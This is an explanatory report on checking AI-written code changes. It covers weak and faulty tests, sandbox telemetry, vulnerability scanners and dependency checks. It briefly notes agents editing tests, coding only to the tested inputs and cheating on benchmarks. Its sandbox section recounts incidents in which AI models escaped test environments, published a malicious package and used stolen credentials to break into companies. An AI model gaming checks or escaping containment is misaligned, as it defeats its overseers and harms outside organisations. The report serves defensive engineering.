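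On 53 tasks, some of the new tests wrongly required details of the known fix that a correct alternative need not share. The team corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If those tasks are left out instead, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, about 15% of the total. The exact share depends on judgement, but a substantial number of wrong patches had passed on either count. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples led to the same conclusion with a newer model.

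The team examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. The upload function is an example of an incomplete fix. Like *SWE-PROOF*, however, the method needs a known fix, and a new change doesn't have one.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter definition of a wrong patch to SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks for training agents. A patch counted as wrong only if two AI models judged it wrong and a script produced the same output on the original code and the known fix but a different output on the patch. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the hidden tests, 26.1% met this definition, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the wrong patches, and one agreed with the verdict on 10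 and the other on 12. The patches came from a small model, so leading agents may well do better.

The definition also means that every confirmed case was a regression, because the patch changed behavior that the original program and the correct fix shared. One patch to the data-analysis library pandas passed every original test but ignored one of a function's options.

Regressions can build up when an agent keeps working on the same code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on series of dependent tasks in one codebase. Frontier models score over 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score on these series was 38.03%. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but failed to keep earlier ones working, and early bugs spread into later tasks. Rerunning regression tests at every merge can stop this build-up, but only for behaviour the tests cover.

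### Patches that pass tests but not review

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, would accept patches that pass tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of those, which shows how strict or inconsistent their reviews were.

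METR used 68% as its baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so that 34% acceptance would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in maintainers' decisions.

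The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). Better tests could catch many problems of the first two kinds but few quality problems, so the 24-point gap does not measure how often malfunctioning code passes the tests. The mix of reasons also varied between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, overall acceptance barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now fell short only on quality.

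METR cautions that the study does not establish a limit on what the agents can do, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers worked without CI, on old issues, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The baseline rests on only 47 human patches, so it could be several points too high or too low, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current agents may do considerably better, but passing tests would still not be the same as meeting a project's standards.

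### Correct changes that fail

Tests can also reject correct changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applies the 59.4% to every task, but it also describes the faults. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked functions that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had created the Verified version in 2024 partly to remove such problems, and had people screen its tasks for them.

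OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some are too strict and others are too vague or misleading, so the 30% is not purely a false-rejection rate. Someone who had separately audited the whole set estimated in a LessWrong forum discussion, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of Pro's tests required class names exactly as the original programmer had written them.

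The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This need not conflict with these audits, because the sample was small and a patch can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is too strict. OpenAI also looked specifically at tasks that models often fail, where faulty tests are likely to be more common.

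Zhang and colleagues found this concentration in SWE-Gym. In their main sample, 74% of the tasks that their base model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, a fault they could not repair by clarifying the task, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. They confirmed a fault only if an AI agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue as stated and the tests rejected it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one such fault, including faults the team later repaired. In one case, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. However, AI models judged whether the alternative fixes were reasonable. When two people reviewed 45 of the disputed assertions, they agreed that 33 required something the task had left open.

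A team deciding whether to admit a change is in a somewhat better position, because an agent can usually read the project's existing tests before it starts. Those tests may also legitimately check details that the request leaves out. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test that requires an error message's exact wording. It is a fair regression test, since other programs may rely on that wording, but an unfair test of whether someone has solved an issue that never mentions it. When a test fails, the team should therefore investigate whether the code or the test is at fault. An agent that is simply told to make the test pass may change correct code to match a faulty test.

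### Tests written by agents

Agents sometimes edit tests or write code that handles only the tested inputs. Even without such manipulation, the tests they add can be weak. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) searched for assertions in the lines that five coding agents added to test files. They found that 80.2% of the 86,156 patches added no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a result exists.

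This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because an agent may edit a test file that already contains good assertions without adding another. New test files provide a fairer comparison, and the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates may have changed since.

A strong assertion can still be wrong. Suppose an agent runs the upload function and copies the output into a test, asserting that `../up-private/key` gives `/srv/up-private/key`. Banik and colleagues' method would count this assertion as strong because it compares an exact value. The test would pass, but it would fail if someone corrected the function. Banik and colleagues cite experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that recorded what a program did instead of what it should have done.

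*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' tests with human ones and found that 85.4% of the agents' assertions were strong, against 88.1% of the human ones. These percentages leave out files in which the study's tool recognised no assertions. Banik and colleagues would count those files as weak, so the two studies are compatible. But the tool could not properly read assertions in the style of pytest, a popular Python testing framework, and it found assertions in only 7% of the human files. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence that agents test as well as people do. The agents' tests did include a wider range of edge cases, such as zero, null and empty lists.

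The agents' tests also contained more of the patterns that tend to make tests flaky, so that they pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. On Jhanglani and colleagues' measure, agents scored 0.41 and people 0.30, mainly because the agents' tests made more use of random values and files on disk. The difference suggests a higher risk of flakiness, but the paper reports no results from rerunning the tests, so it doesn't show how often they were flaky.

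Flaky tests can block sound changes and let faulty ones through. If 100 tests each fail at random in 1% of runs, at least one will fail in 63% of suite runs on a sound change. Teams often rerun the tests that failed. But if a bug makes a test fail in half of its runs and the gate allows three attempts, the bug gets through seven times out of eight.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) shows in more detail what an agent's own tests can miss. In the study, Claude Code rebuilt ten Linux utilities from their documentation, with agents first deriving a feature checklist and tests from the same text. Under fuzz testing, the AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written originals and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

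However, fuzz testing does not reveal whether a feature exists. In the AI-written version of `less`, a program for reading text in a terminal, eleven command-line options had no effect because the program accepted and stored them but never used them. This went undetected through four rounds of AI review and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

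The new version of `make`, a tool that builds programs from source code, passed every test the agents had generated and went through more than 20 rounds of review, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues then tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, including the PostgreSQL database, and spent about another week working on the missing features this exposed. These builds were a better test because other programmers had written the build instructions for their own projects, without relying on the agents' reading of the manual.

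## What does watching the code run in a sandbox add?

A sandbox isolates a running program, so that harmful code cannot reach anything that matters, and records what the program does. This record, called telemetry, also captures unexpected side effects that a test would miss, because a test checks only the results its author thought to check.

*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that checks Python packages before an application uses them. The package runs without administrator rights, with capped resources and a read-only main file system. A filter limits its system calls, which are requests to the operating system for a file, a process or the network. The filter has to allow one powerful call that lets one process inspect another, because the recording tool depends on it, and this can slightly weaken containment.

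### What the log contains

Programs need system calls for almost everything they do outside their own memory, so a log of these calls supplies most of the telemetry. The entries that matter most for security are:

- file access, meaning which paths the program read, wrote or deleted;
- child processes, meaning other programs that it started, such as a command shell;
- name lookups, in which it asked for the network address behind a domain name;
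- network traffic, meaning the addresses it contacted and the data it exchanged.

Preflight also compares the disk before and after the run. Name lookups go to a sinkhole, a stand-in that logs each request without leading to the real destination.

The upload function from the running example only calculates a path, so running it alone would leave almost nothing in the log. The sandbox has to run the whole server, which calls the function and then saves the file. Suppose the rule is that the server may write only inside the directory `/srv/up`:

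| Name supplied by the user | What the log shows | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `photo.jpg` | The server writes `/srv/up/photo.jpg` | Allowed |
| `../../etc/passwd` | The server returns an error and writes nothing | Nothing to object to |
| `../up-private/key` | The server writes `/srv/up-private/key` | Violation |

The third row exposes the flaw even if nobody wrote an assertion about that name. But something has to supply the name during the run. Otherwise, the log shows only writes under `/srv/up`, and the change looks safe.

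### From a log to a verdict

A rule like this one lists what the program may touch, and anything not on the list counts as a violation. It is much shorter than a full specification because it doesn't describe what the program should achieve. Somebody still has to write it, which can take a lot of work for a large program with many legitimate connections.

The alternative is to compare the new version with the previous one. Preflight does this in five steps:

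1. It reads the application's source code and lists the functions that the application uses from the package.
2. An AI model writes a short program that calls those functions. A fixed checker rejects the program if it leaves any of them out.
3. The sandbox runs this program with the old version of the package and then with the new one.
4. Preflight reduces each log to a fingerprint, a set of security-relevant actions, and drops details such as temporary file names and process numbers that change on every run.
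5. It removes the old version's actions from the new version's.

If F(old) and F(new) are the two fingerprints, the last step calculates:

Δ = F(new) \ F(old)

Δ contains only the actions that are new. Some of these, such as contacting a new address or starting a new program, count as critical. Two or more critical findings make the verdict "malicious", one makes it "suspicious" and none makes it "clean", unless static analysis has found something critical.

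A team could compare a candidate change with the main branch in the same way. This would not help much with the upload function, because a new feature has no previous version. If the main branch already contained the flaw, both versions would write to `/srv/up-private` and the comparison would not reveal it. The fingerprint also needs to record more than the fact that the server writes files, because otherwise the first and third rows of the table would look the same.

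### Side effects and right answers

Telemetry can reveal behavior that a test would miss. When Jandali and colleagues' program created a model with a compromised version of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, telemetry showed that the package contacted new addresses and started `curl`, a tool for transferring data. A test of model creation would normally check only the returned model.

But telemetry rarely shows whether a program's output is correct. If a server saved every upload as `/srv/up/x`, which the component specification also allowed, the log would show only permitted writes. A program that miscalculates tax leaves much the same log as a correct one. Sandbox runs and tests therefore work best together, with tests supplying inputs and checking the answers while the sandbox monitors the program's other behavior.

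### How well it detects malicious code

Most measurements come from packages in public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The Package Analysis project, run by an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation, runs new packages in a sandbox and records the files they access, the addresses they connect to and the commands they run. Brown and Wheeler (2022), in *Introducing Package Analysis*, reported that the project had identified more than 200 malicious packages in one month. This count shows that the method finds real attacks, but not how many it misses or how many harmless packages it flags.

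Studies with labelled packages measure both. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, ran 11 detectors on the same npm packages. One of the detectors, Packj, can trace a package while it runs. Mehedi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *DySec*, traced PyPI packages during and just after installation and trained a classifier on the traces.

| Study | Tool | Malicious cases caught | Harmless packages flagged |
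|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Packj, tracing mode | 95.5% of 6,420 | 63.9% of 7,288 |
| Mehedi and colleagues | DySec | About 95% of roughly 1,070 | About 3% of roughly 1,070 |
| Jandali and colleagues | Preflight | 4 of 5 | 0 of 100 |

Packj raises false alarms because it flags code for what it can do, which Guo and colleagues call capability, rather than what it is for, which they call intent. The same call can start a build script or give an attacker control of the machine, and a tool that flags the call itself will flag both. The harmless packages in this study were popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms than a random selection would. Even so, GuardDog, a static-analysis tool, flagged only about 2.5% of them and caught 89.9% of the malicious packages, so watching a program run is not automatically better than reading it.

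DySec's classifier uses combinations of actions and does far better, but it also has trouble distinguishing malicious behavior from legitimate behavior. It flagged PySocks, a package that routes network connections through another server. PyPI's maintainers replied that PySocks is meant to do this, but they removed four other packages the researchers had reported.

The 3% false-alarm rate would also be a bigger problem on PyPI than in the test, because malicious packages are much rarer there. (The paper gives 1.6%, but that is a share of all the packages tested, including malicious ones.) About half of the test packages were malicious, while Mehedi and colleagues put the share on PyPI at 1.2%. Of 10,000 packages with that mix, 120 would be malicious, and DySec would catch about 114 of them. It would also flag about 300 of the 9,880 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in four would be real.

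Preflight flagged none of 100 harmless packages, but by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, even if the packages had been a random sample. Its detection result covers only four attacks in five settings. In one setting, two of the three critical findings came from the sandbox's own sinkhole and name server. Without those two findings, Preflight's rules would have produced a verdict of "suspicious" rather than "malicious".

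This kind of method can look much more accurate on a small sample than on a large one. *Scaling Up* (Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of Android apps that someone had altered and republished. The method runs the original and the altered app, and calls the altered one malware if it makes any sensitive call that the original did not. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.89 out of 1 on the original 102 pairs of apps, but 0.54 on 4,076 pairs. The method missed 1,170 of 1,337 samples from one common family of adware. In each miss, the altered app made no new kind of sensitive call during the run, either because the added code did not run or because it used only calls that the original also made.

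All of these studies measure how well a sandbox detects malicious code. They do not show how often it would expose a coding agent's mistakes, which may not involve contacting a strange address or running an unexpected program.

### Behaviour that a run does not show

A log covers only the code that ran. Jandali and colleagues tested this on two of the compromised packages, Ultralytics and ctx. Both were classified as clean when the sandbox only imported them, as a program does before using a package, but as malicious when it called the functions that the application used.

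In the attack on LiteLLM, a package for calling AI models, an application that used the package as an ordinary client never reached the compromised code, and Preflight's verdict was clean. When the researchers tested a second application that ran LiteLLM's proxy server, the verdict was malicious. The clean verdict was reasonable for the first application as it stood, but that run gave no warning of what would happen if a later change started the proxy server.

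Behaviour also depends on the machine. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analysed 7.6 million runs of Windows programs on 5.4 million real computers. For each program, they counted actions, such as creating a file, and measured the gap between its longer and shorter runs on different machines. For half of the malicious programs, the longest quarter of runs contained at least 59 more actions than the shortest quarter. The median gap for harmless programs was 8. Some of the variation had mundane causes. One piracy tool usually created four files but created only two in 6 of its 62 runs because it failed to run properly.

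Harmless programs used different file names and settings on different machines but mostly kept the same ones from week to week on any one machine. A team comparing old and new versions should therefore run both on the same machine, or it may mistake a difference between machines for a difference between versions.

A sandbox run can also miss behavior that depends on the date or the input. Code that produces a month-end report won't run during a ten-minute test on the 12th, and a function for very large uploads won't run until someone uploads a large file. Programs that depend on outside servers can change their behavior without any edit to their code. One of the malicious programs in Avllazagaj and colleagues' data stopped downloading its files around the second week of April 2018, although it continued to run.

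A simulated network creates a related problem, because a program may need a real response before it continues. The source of one compromised package, DurableTask, contained a downloader. In Preflight's sandbox, the package looked up a domain name and tried to connect, but it never wrote the expected file or started the expected program. The log recorded the attempt, but not what would have followed a successful download. Allowing real network access would show more of the package's behavior but weaken containment.

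### Seeing more, or denying the rest

One remedy is to run the program in several different environments. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that the file names from a single run were enough to recognise, on average, 82% of a malicious program's other runs. Using names from three machines raised this to about 90%. They recommend running the program on three to seven varied machines, depending on what the analyst wants to capture, and again about three weeks later. The study measured recognition of Windows malware, and its data did not include network activity, so it does not establish how many machines a pull request needs. But the results suggest that running a program on more machines reveals more than running it on more days.

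Longer runs help detect delayed behaviour. DySec traces each package for 120 seconds, and Mehedi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss actions that happen later or only when someone uses the package. A gate that decides within minutes cannot run code for three weeks, so some observation has to continue after admission, for example through staged release.

Replaying real requests makes the inputs more realistic. A team records requests from users, removes private data, sends the same requests to the old and new versions in the sandbox and compares the logs. This exercises the features people use, in combinations a test author might not think of. It would still miss the upload flaw unless someone had already tried a name like `../up-private/key`. Requests that charge a card or send an email also need a stand-in for the outside service, which brings back the problem of the simulated network.

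These remedies make the log more complete, but none can make it cover everything. Denial by default instead blocks any action that a rule does not explicitly allow. Handrick and colleagues describe a way to build such rules automatically for Android apps. A tool first explores the app and records its sensitive calls, and the sandbox then blocks any sensitive call that was not recorded. Code that never ran during the exploration therefore cannot make a new sensitive call unnoticed later. However, a legitimate feature that the tool failed to explore may stop working, so an incomplete run causes a false rejection or an outage instead of a security hole.

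The operating system could let the upload server write only in `/srv/up`. The request for `../up-private/key` would then fail, even though the function still returned the wrong path. Because the restriction applies to the file's actual destination, it would also stop uploads through a symbolic link to the private directory, which the proof about path names could not rule out.

Blocking the server from writing to `/srv/up-private` stops the harm but leaves the flaw in the code. The restriction has to apply on the production machine, because a block in the sandbox doesn't protect the files there. Even in production, it would not stop one user from overwriting another's file inside `/srv/up`. And if a later feature needed the server to write to `/srv/up-private`, someone would have to relax the rule, which would make the flaw exploitable again.

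### Evidence that the sandbox is closed

A sandbox can also fail to contain the program. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models had reached real systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. AI agents were using those environments for cybersecurity exercises rather than to test pull requests, but the environments relied on the same kind of containment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes runs in which models had internet access because of a misconfiguration that nobody had noticed, although the models had been told they had none. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, grouped into three incidents, in which a model had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped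 reveal the problem sooner.

In one of these incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, where it remained for about an hour. A security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware, installed this one and ran its hidden code. The code sent out the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. The scanner had run untrusted code in an environment with working credentials and internet access.

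OpenAI had controls in place, but they failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

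These failures call for different evidence. A team can find an open connection with a harmless probe, a small program that tries to reach an outside address, read the host's files and write outside its own directory. If any attempt succeeds, the gate should not use the sandbox. The probe should run in every new sandbox, because the settings may have changed since the last one. But it tests only the routes its author thought of, so it will not find an unknown vulnerability in the barrier itself. That risk calls for a second barrier, no real credentials inside the sandbox, and alarms that somebody acts on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists similar remedies: confined execution with several layers of defence, regular automated security testing, and better monitoring and alerts.

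## What does a clean vulnerability scan mean?

When a pull request shows "security scan passed", the result could come from any of four tools:

- Static analysis reads the new code and compares it with rules that describe insecure patterns.
- Dependency lookup takes the names and versions of the outside packages a program uses and searches for them in databases of known vulnerabilities.
- Secret scanning searches the files for passwords, access tokens and private keys.
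- Model-based review has an AI model read the code and report security problems.

The upload function uses only Python's standard library and contains no password, so dependency lookup and secret scanning would both correctly report nothing. The function would still let users write to `/srv/up-private`. A gate should therefore record which tool ran and with which rules, because the meaning of "no vulnerabilities found" depends on both.

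### Following data from source to sink

Many security flaws arise because data from an outsider reaches a sensitive operation without a proper check. To find them, a static analyser needs three lists. Sources are the places where outside data enters, such as a web request. Sinks are operations that hostile data can make dangerous, such as opening a file or running a command. Sanitisers are checks or transformations that make the data safe. The analyser then traces the data flow, the route that a value takes through the program. For the upload server, it works like this:

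1. The server reads `name` from a web request. This is a source, so the analyser marks the value as tainted, meaning that an outsider controls it.
2. The server passes `name` to `upload_path`, which joins it to the base directory and normalises the result. The new value, `path`, depends on `name`, so it is tainted too.
3. The function checks that `path` starts with `/srv/up`. If the rules count this check as a sanitiser, the analyser removes the mark.
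4. The function returns `path`, and the server opens that file for writing. This is a sink, so the analyser reports a flaw if the value is still tainted.

A scanner that treats any prefix check as a sanitiser removes the mark at step 3 and reports nothing. A stricter rule accepts a prefix check only if the prefix ends with a path separator, as in `/srv/up/`. The function leaves out the final slash, so the mark stays and the scanner reports the flaw. Adding the slash clears the warning and fixes the code, because `/srv/up-private/key` does not begin with `/srv/up/`. But if the agent fixed the function by comparing path components, the code would contain no prefix check, and the scanner would report the safe version unless the strict rule also accepted that method.

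The analyser also has to trace the data's whole route from source to sink. If the code that reads the request and saves the file is in another file, a scanner that follows data within one file at a time finds neither a source nor a sink. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, avoids this by storing the program in a database and tracing data across functions. It also notes that fixed lists of sources and sinks cause both missed flaws and false alarms, because they don't reflect what a particular application does.

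### Recall, precision and rare flaws

Recall is the share of real flaws that a scanner reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. The false-alarm rate is the share of changes without flaws that the scanner flags.

Suppose a team scans 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a flaw. The scanner has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
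| Flawed changes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Precision is 10 out of 108, or about 9%. As with DySec's alarms on PyPI, most are false because real cases are rare.

The clean results matter more for admission. Ten of the 892 clean changes are flawed, which is 1.1%, compared with 2% before the scan. In general:

odds of a flaw after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

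In this example the multiplier is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, so a clean scan cuts the odds of a flaw by nearly half. If a scanner flags flawed and sound code equally often, the multiplier is 1 and a clean scan provides no evidence, however many flaws the scanner finds.

### Scanners on real vulnerabilities

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) came close to measuring this multiplier. The study used 20,000 versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with it fixed. A version counted as flagged if the scanner reported any security problem in the files the fix changed.

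| Scanner | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

The 2026 release of CodeQL has a multiplier of 1.01, so a clean result gave no indication of whether the vulnerability was present. It caught more vulnerable versions than the 2021 release only because it flagged more code overall, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. Infer's 2024 release was the only one that clearly distinguished vulnerable versions from non-vulnerable ones, but its multiplier is still about 0.95.

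This test is demanding because a fixed version may differ from the vulnerable one by only a few lines, and it may contain other flaws that the scanner correctly reports. Files with a history of vulnerabilities may also trigger more warnings than ordinary code, so a clean scan could be stronger evidence for ordinary changes. But the scoring was generous, because it counted any warning in the right file as a detection. When Tang and colleagues examined a set of extreme cases by hand, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the fix had changed. In one version of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow both before and after the fix, which dealt with a different problem, an empty length header.

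A scan can also come back clean because the scanner did not read the code properly. Every Semgrep run in the study reported success, but about 79% logged parsing errors or timeouts, and in 109 cases Semgrep scanned no files. A gate should check how many files the scanner read and which errors it logged before accepting a clean result.

Results for Java are also poor. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects and studied the ten rules that produced the most false alarms. These rules found 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities they were meant to detect. The rule for unsafe file paths, the kind of flaw in the upload function, found 5 of 52. It reported 53 data routes connected to those vulnerabilities and 3,567 others, a precision of about 1.5%, although some of the others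 may be real but unrecorded flaws. *QLCoder* (2025) reports a higher detection rate for CodeQL, 20% of 130 Java vulnerabilities, with an average precision of about 5.5%.

Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 500 false alarms to find their causes. In 37% of them, CodeQL had missed a check or some other constraint that made the code safe. For example, it warned that a name from a web request could make Apache Jena, a data-management program, delete an arbitrary directory, but Jena first checked that the name belonged to a registered dataset. Another 29% were in code that outsiders could not normally reach, such as tests and offline tools. In 28%, CodeQL was wrong about who controlled the data or could see the output, for example when only an administrator could make the request.

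The team then rewrote the rules to recognise these situations. This removed 82% of the 500 false alarms but only 16% of the reports in the wider dataset, because many of the safe patterns were specific to one project. It also removed 7 of the 56 correct reports. The two prefix rules for the upload function involve the same trade-off, because each extra pattern that a scanner accepts as safe reduces false alarms but can also make it miss real flaws.

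These studies mostly cover human-written code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people checked each AI-generated sample for one designated weakness and judged 39% of the samples vulnerable. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples with 67% precision, and Semgrep found 54% with 52% precision. Precision was far higher than in the Java studies, but the share of vulnerable samples was also much higher than a team would expect among ordinary changes.

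In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested 654 Python files in which two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, had found nothing. One AI agent suggested possible flaws, and a second wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. The attacks succeeded against 83 files (12.7%).

That rate would not apply to ordinary code, because the files came from collections built around insecure or risky programs. Both agents also used the same model, so the second may have accepted some of the first one's mistakes. On the other hand, the team did not attack files in which the first agent suspected nothing, and some of those may be exploitable too. The study shows that the scanners did not cover some weaknesses. Neither scanner reported any cases of one type of predictable random-number generator in the collection, but the agents confirmed 15.

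### Working code that is insecure

The value of a clean scan also depends on how often the code was insecure to begin with. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security-related tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using the model GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 valid runs (16.5%), the code passed the available functional checks but a reviewer confirmed it was insecure.

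In 42 of these cases, the agent had left a dangerous operation in place, often after cosmetic changes such as renaming variables. In another 36, it had added a defence that an attacker could get around. One agent tried to keep file paths inside a directory by comparing strings instead of paths, the same mistake as in the upload function.

The 16.5% is not a failure rate for current agents, because GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more kinds of failure. The figure also leaves out some insecure code, because the reviewer looked only at the 252 results that Bandit or a risk-scoring formula had flagged.

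Benchmarks with security tests measure the gap more directly. *BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) has models build server applications and attacks them with exploits designed by experts. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from open-source Python projects. Human programmers had originally implemented each feature with a vulnerability, which they later fixed. An agent receives only the request, and its code has to pass both functional and security tests.

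The agent with the most working solutions, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%. Nearly four in five of its working solutions were insecure. In one, a password check returned early in certain cases, so an attacker could use the response time to work out which usernames existed. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the proportion of tasks that passed both kinds of tests to only 15.1%, and lowered the proportion that passed the functional tests to 55.4%.

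SusVibes consists of tasks that people had already got wrong, so agents should do better on ordinary changes. Newer models also do better on the benchmark itself. Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs an extended version. *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported that the model, used in the Cursor editor, scored 91.1% for working code and 22.9% for code that was also secure.

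Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* later reported that scoring errors and cheating by agents had inflated some of these results, though security remained far behind functionality after the corrections. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 has a security score of 7.8% in Haynes' post and 11.2% on the leaderboard in Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, so small differences between models mean little. Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which appears to summarise a later version of that leaderboard, gives a best security score of 29.0%, for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor. Even that score would mean most solutions to these tasks were either broken or insecure. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* puts that model's successor first on both measures.

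The problem also exists outside benchmarks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly deployed applications built mainly by prompting an AI system and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. It rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The 91.0% figure counts whole applications, each the result of many edits, so the share of individual changes that introduced a vulnerability would be much lower.

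### What dependency lookup and secret scanning miss

A coding agent often adds outside packages as well as writing code. Dependency lookup compares the list of packages and versions with public databases such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database, OSV and GitHub's advisory database. A typical entry lists a vulnerability's identifier, called a CVE number, and the affected versions.

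Checking package versions against a vulnerability database is particularly useful for AI-written changes because, as OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* explains, models often suggest versions that were current in their training data but have since been found vulnerable. The check can find these reliably if the database is up to date. But it does not usually show whether the application ever calls the vulnerable part of the package, so a correct match may pose no danger.

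A clean lookup covers only flaws that somebody has found and published. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which attackers exploited flaws for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. During that time, the affected packages would have passed every lookup.

Newly published malicious packages cause a similar problem over a shorter period. The package that Anthropic's model published on PyPI during a security exercise stayed online for about an hour. Anyone who looked it up in a database before it was listed there would have found no warning.

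Sometimes the package does not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) checked the packages named in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the names they gave, and open models 21.7%. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore find a name that models tend to invent, publish a malicious package under it, and wait for an agent to install it. The models tested are now old, and current ones may invent fewer names.

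If nobody has registered the invented package name, installation fails and the mistake is obvious. If an attacker has registered it, installation succeeds and the lookup finds no known vulnerability. OWASP recommends checking a new package's age, download count and maintainers, blocking packages below a minimum age, and keeping a list of approved ones. A minimum age gives other people time to discover an attack, but it also delays legitimate new packages, including urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

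In 10 of the 170 failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed, the agent had written a secret such as a password or signing key directly into the code. Secret scanners look for text in the format of a known type of key, or for long strings that appear random. They can easily recognise a cloud provider's access key, but may miss a password that is an ordinary word. When a scanner finds a real secret, the team has to cancel it and issue a new one, because deleting the line leaves the secret in the repository's history.

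### AI vulnerability finders

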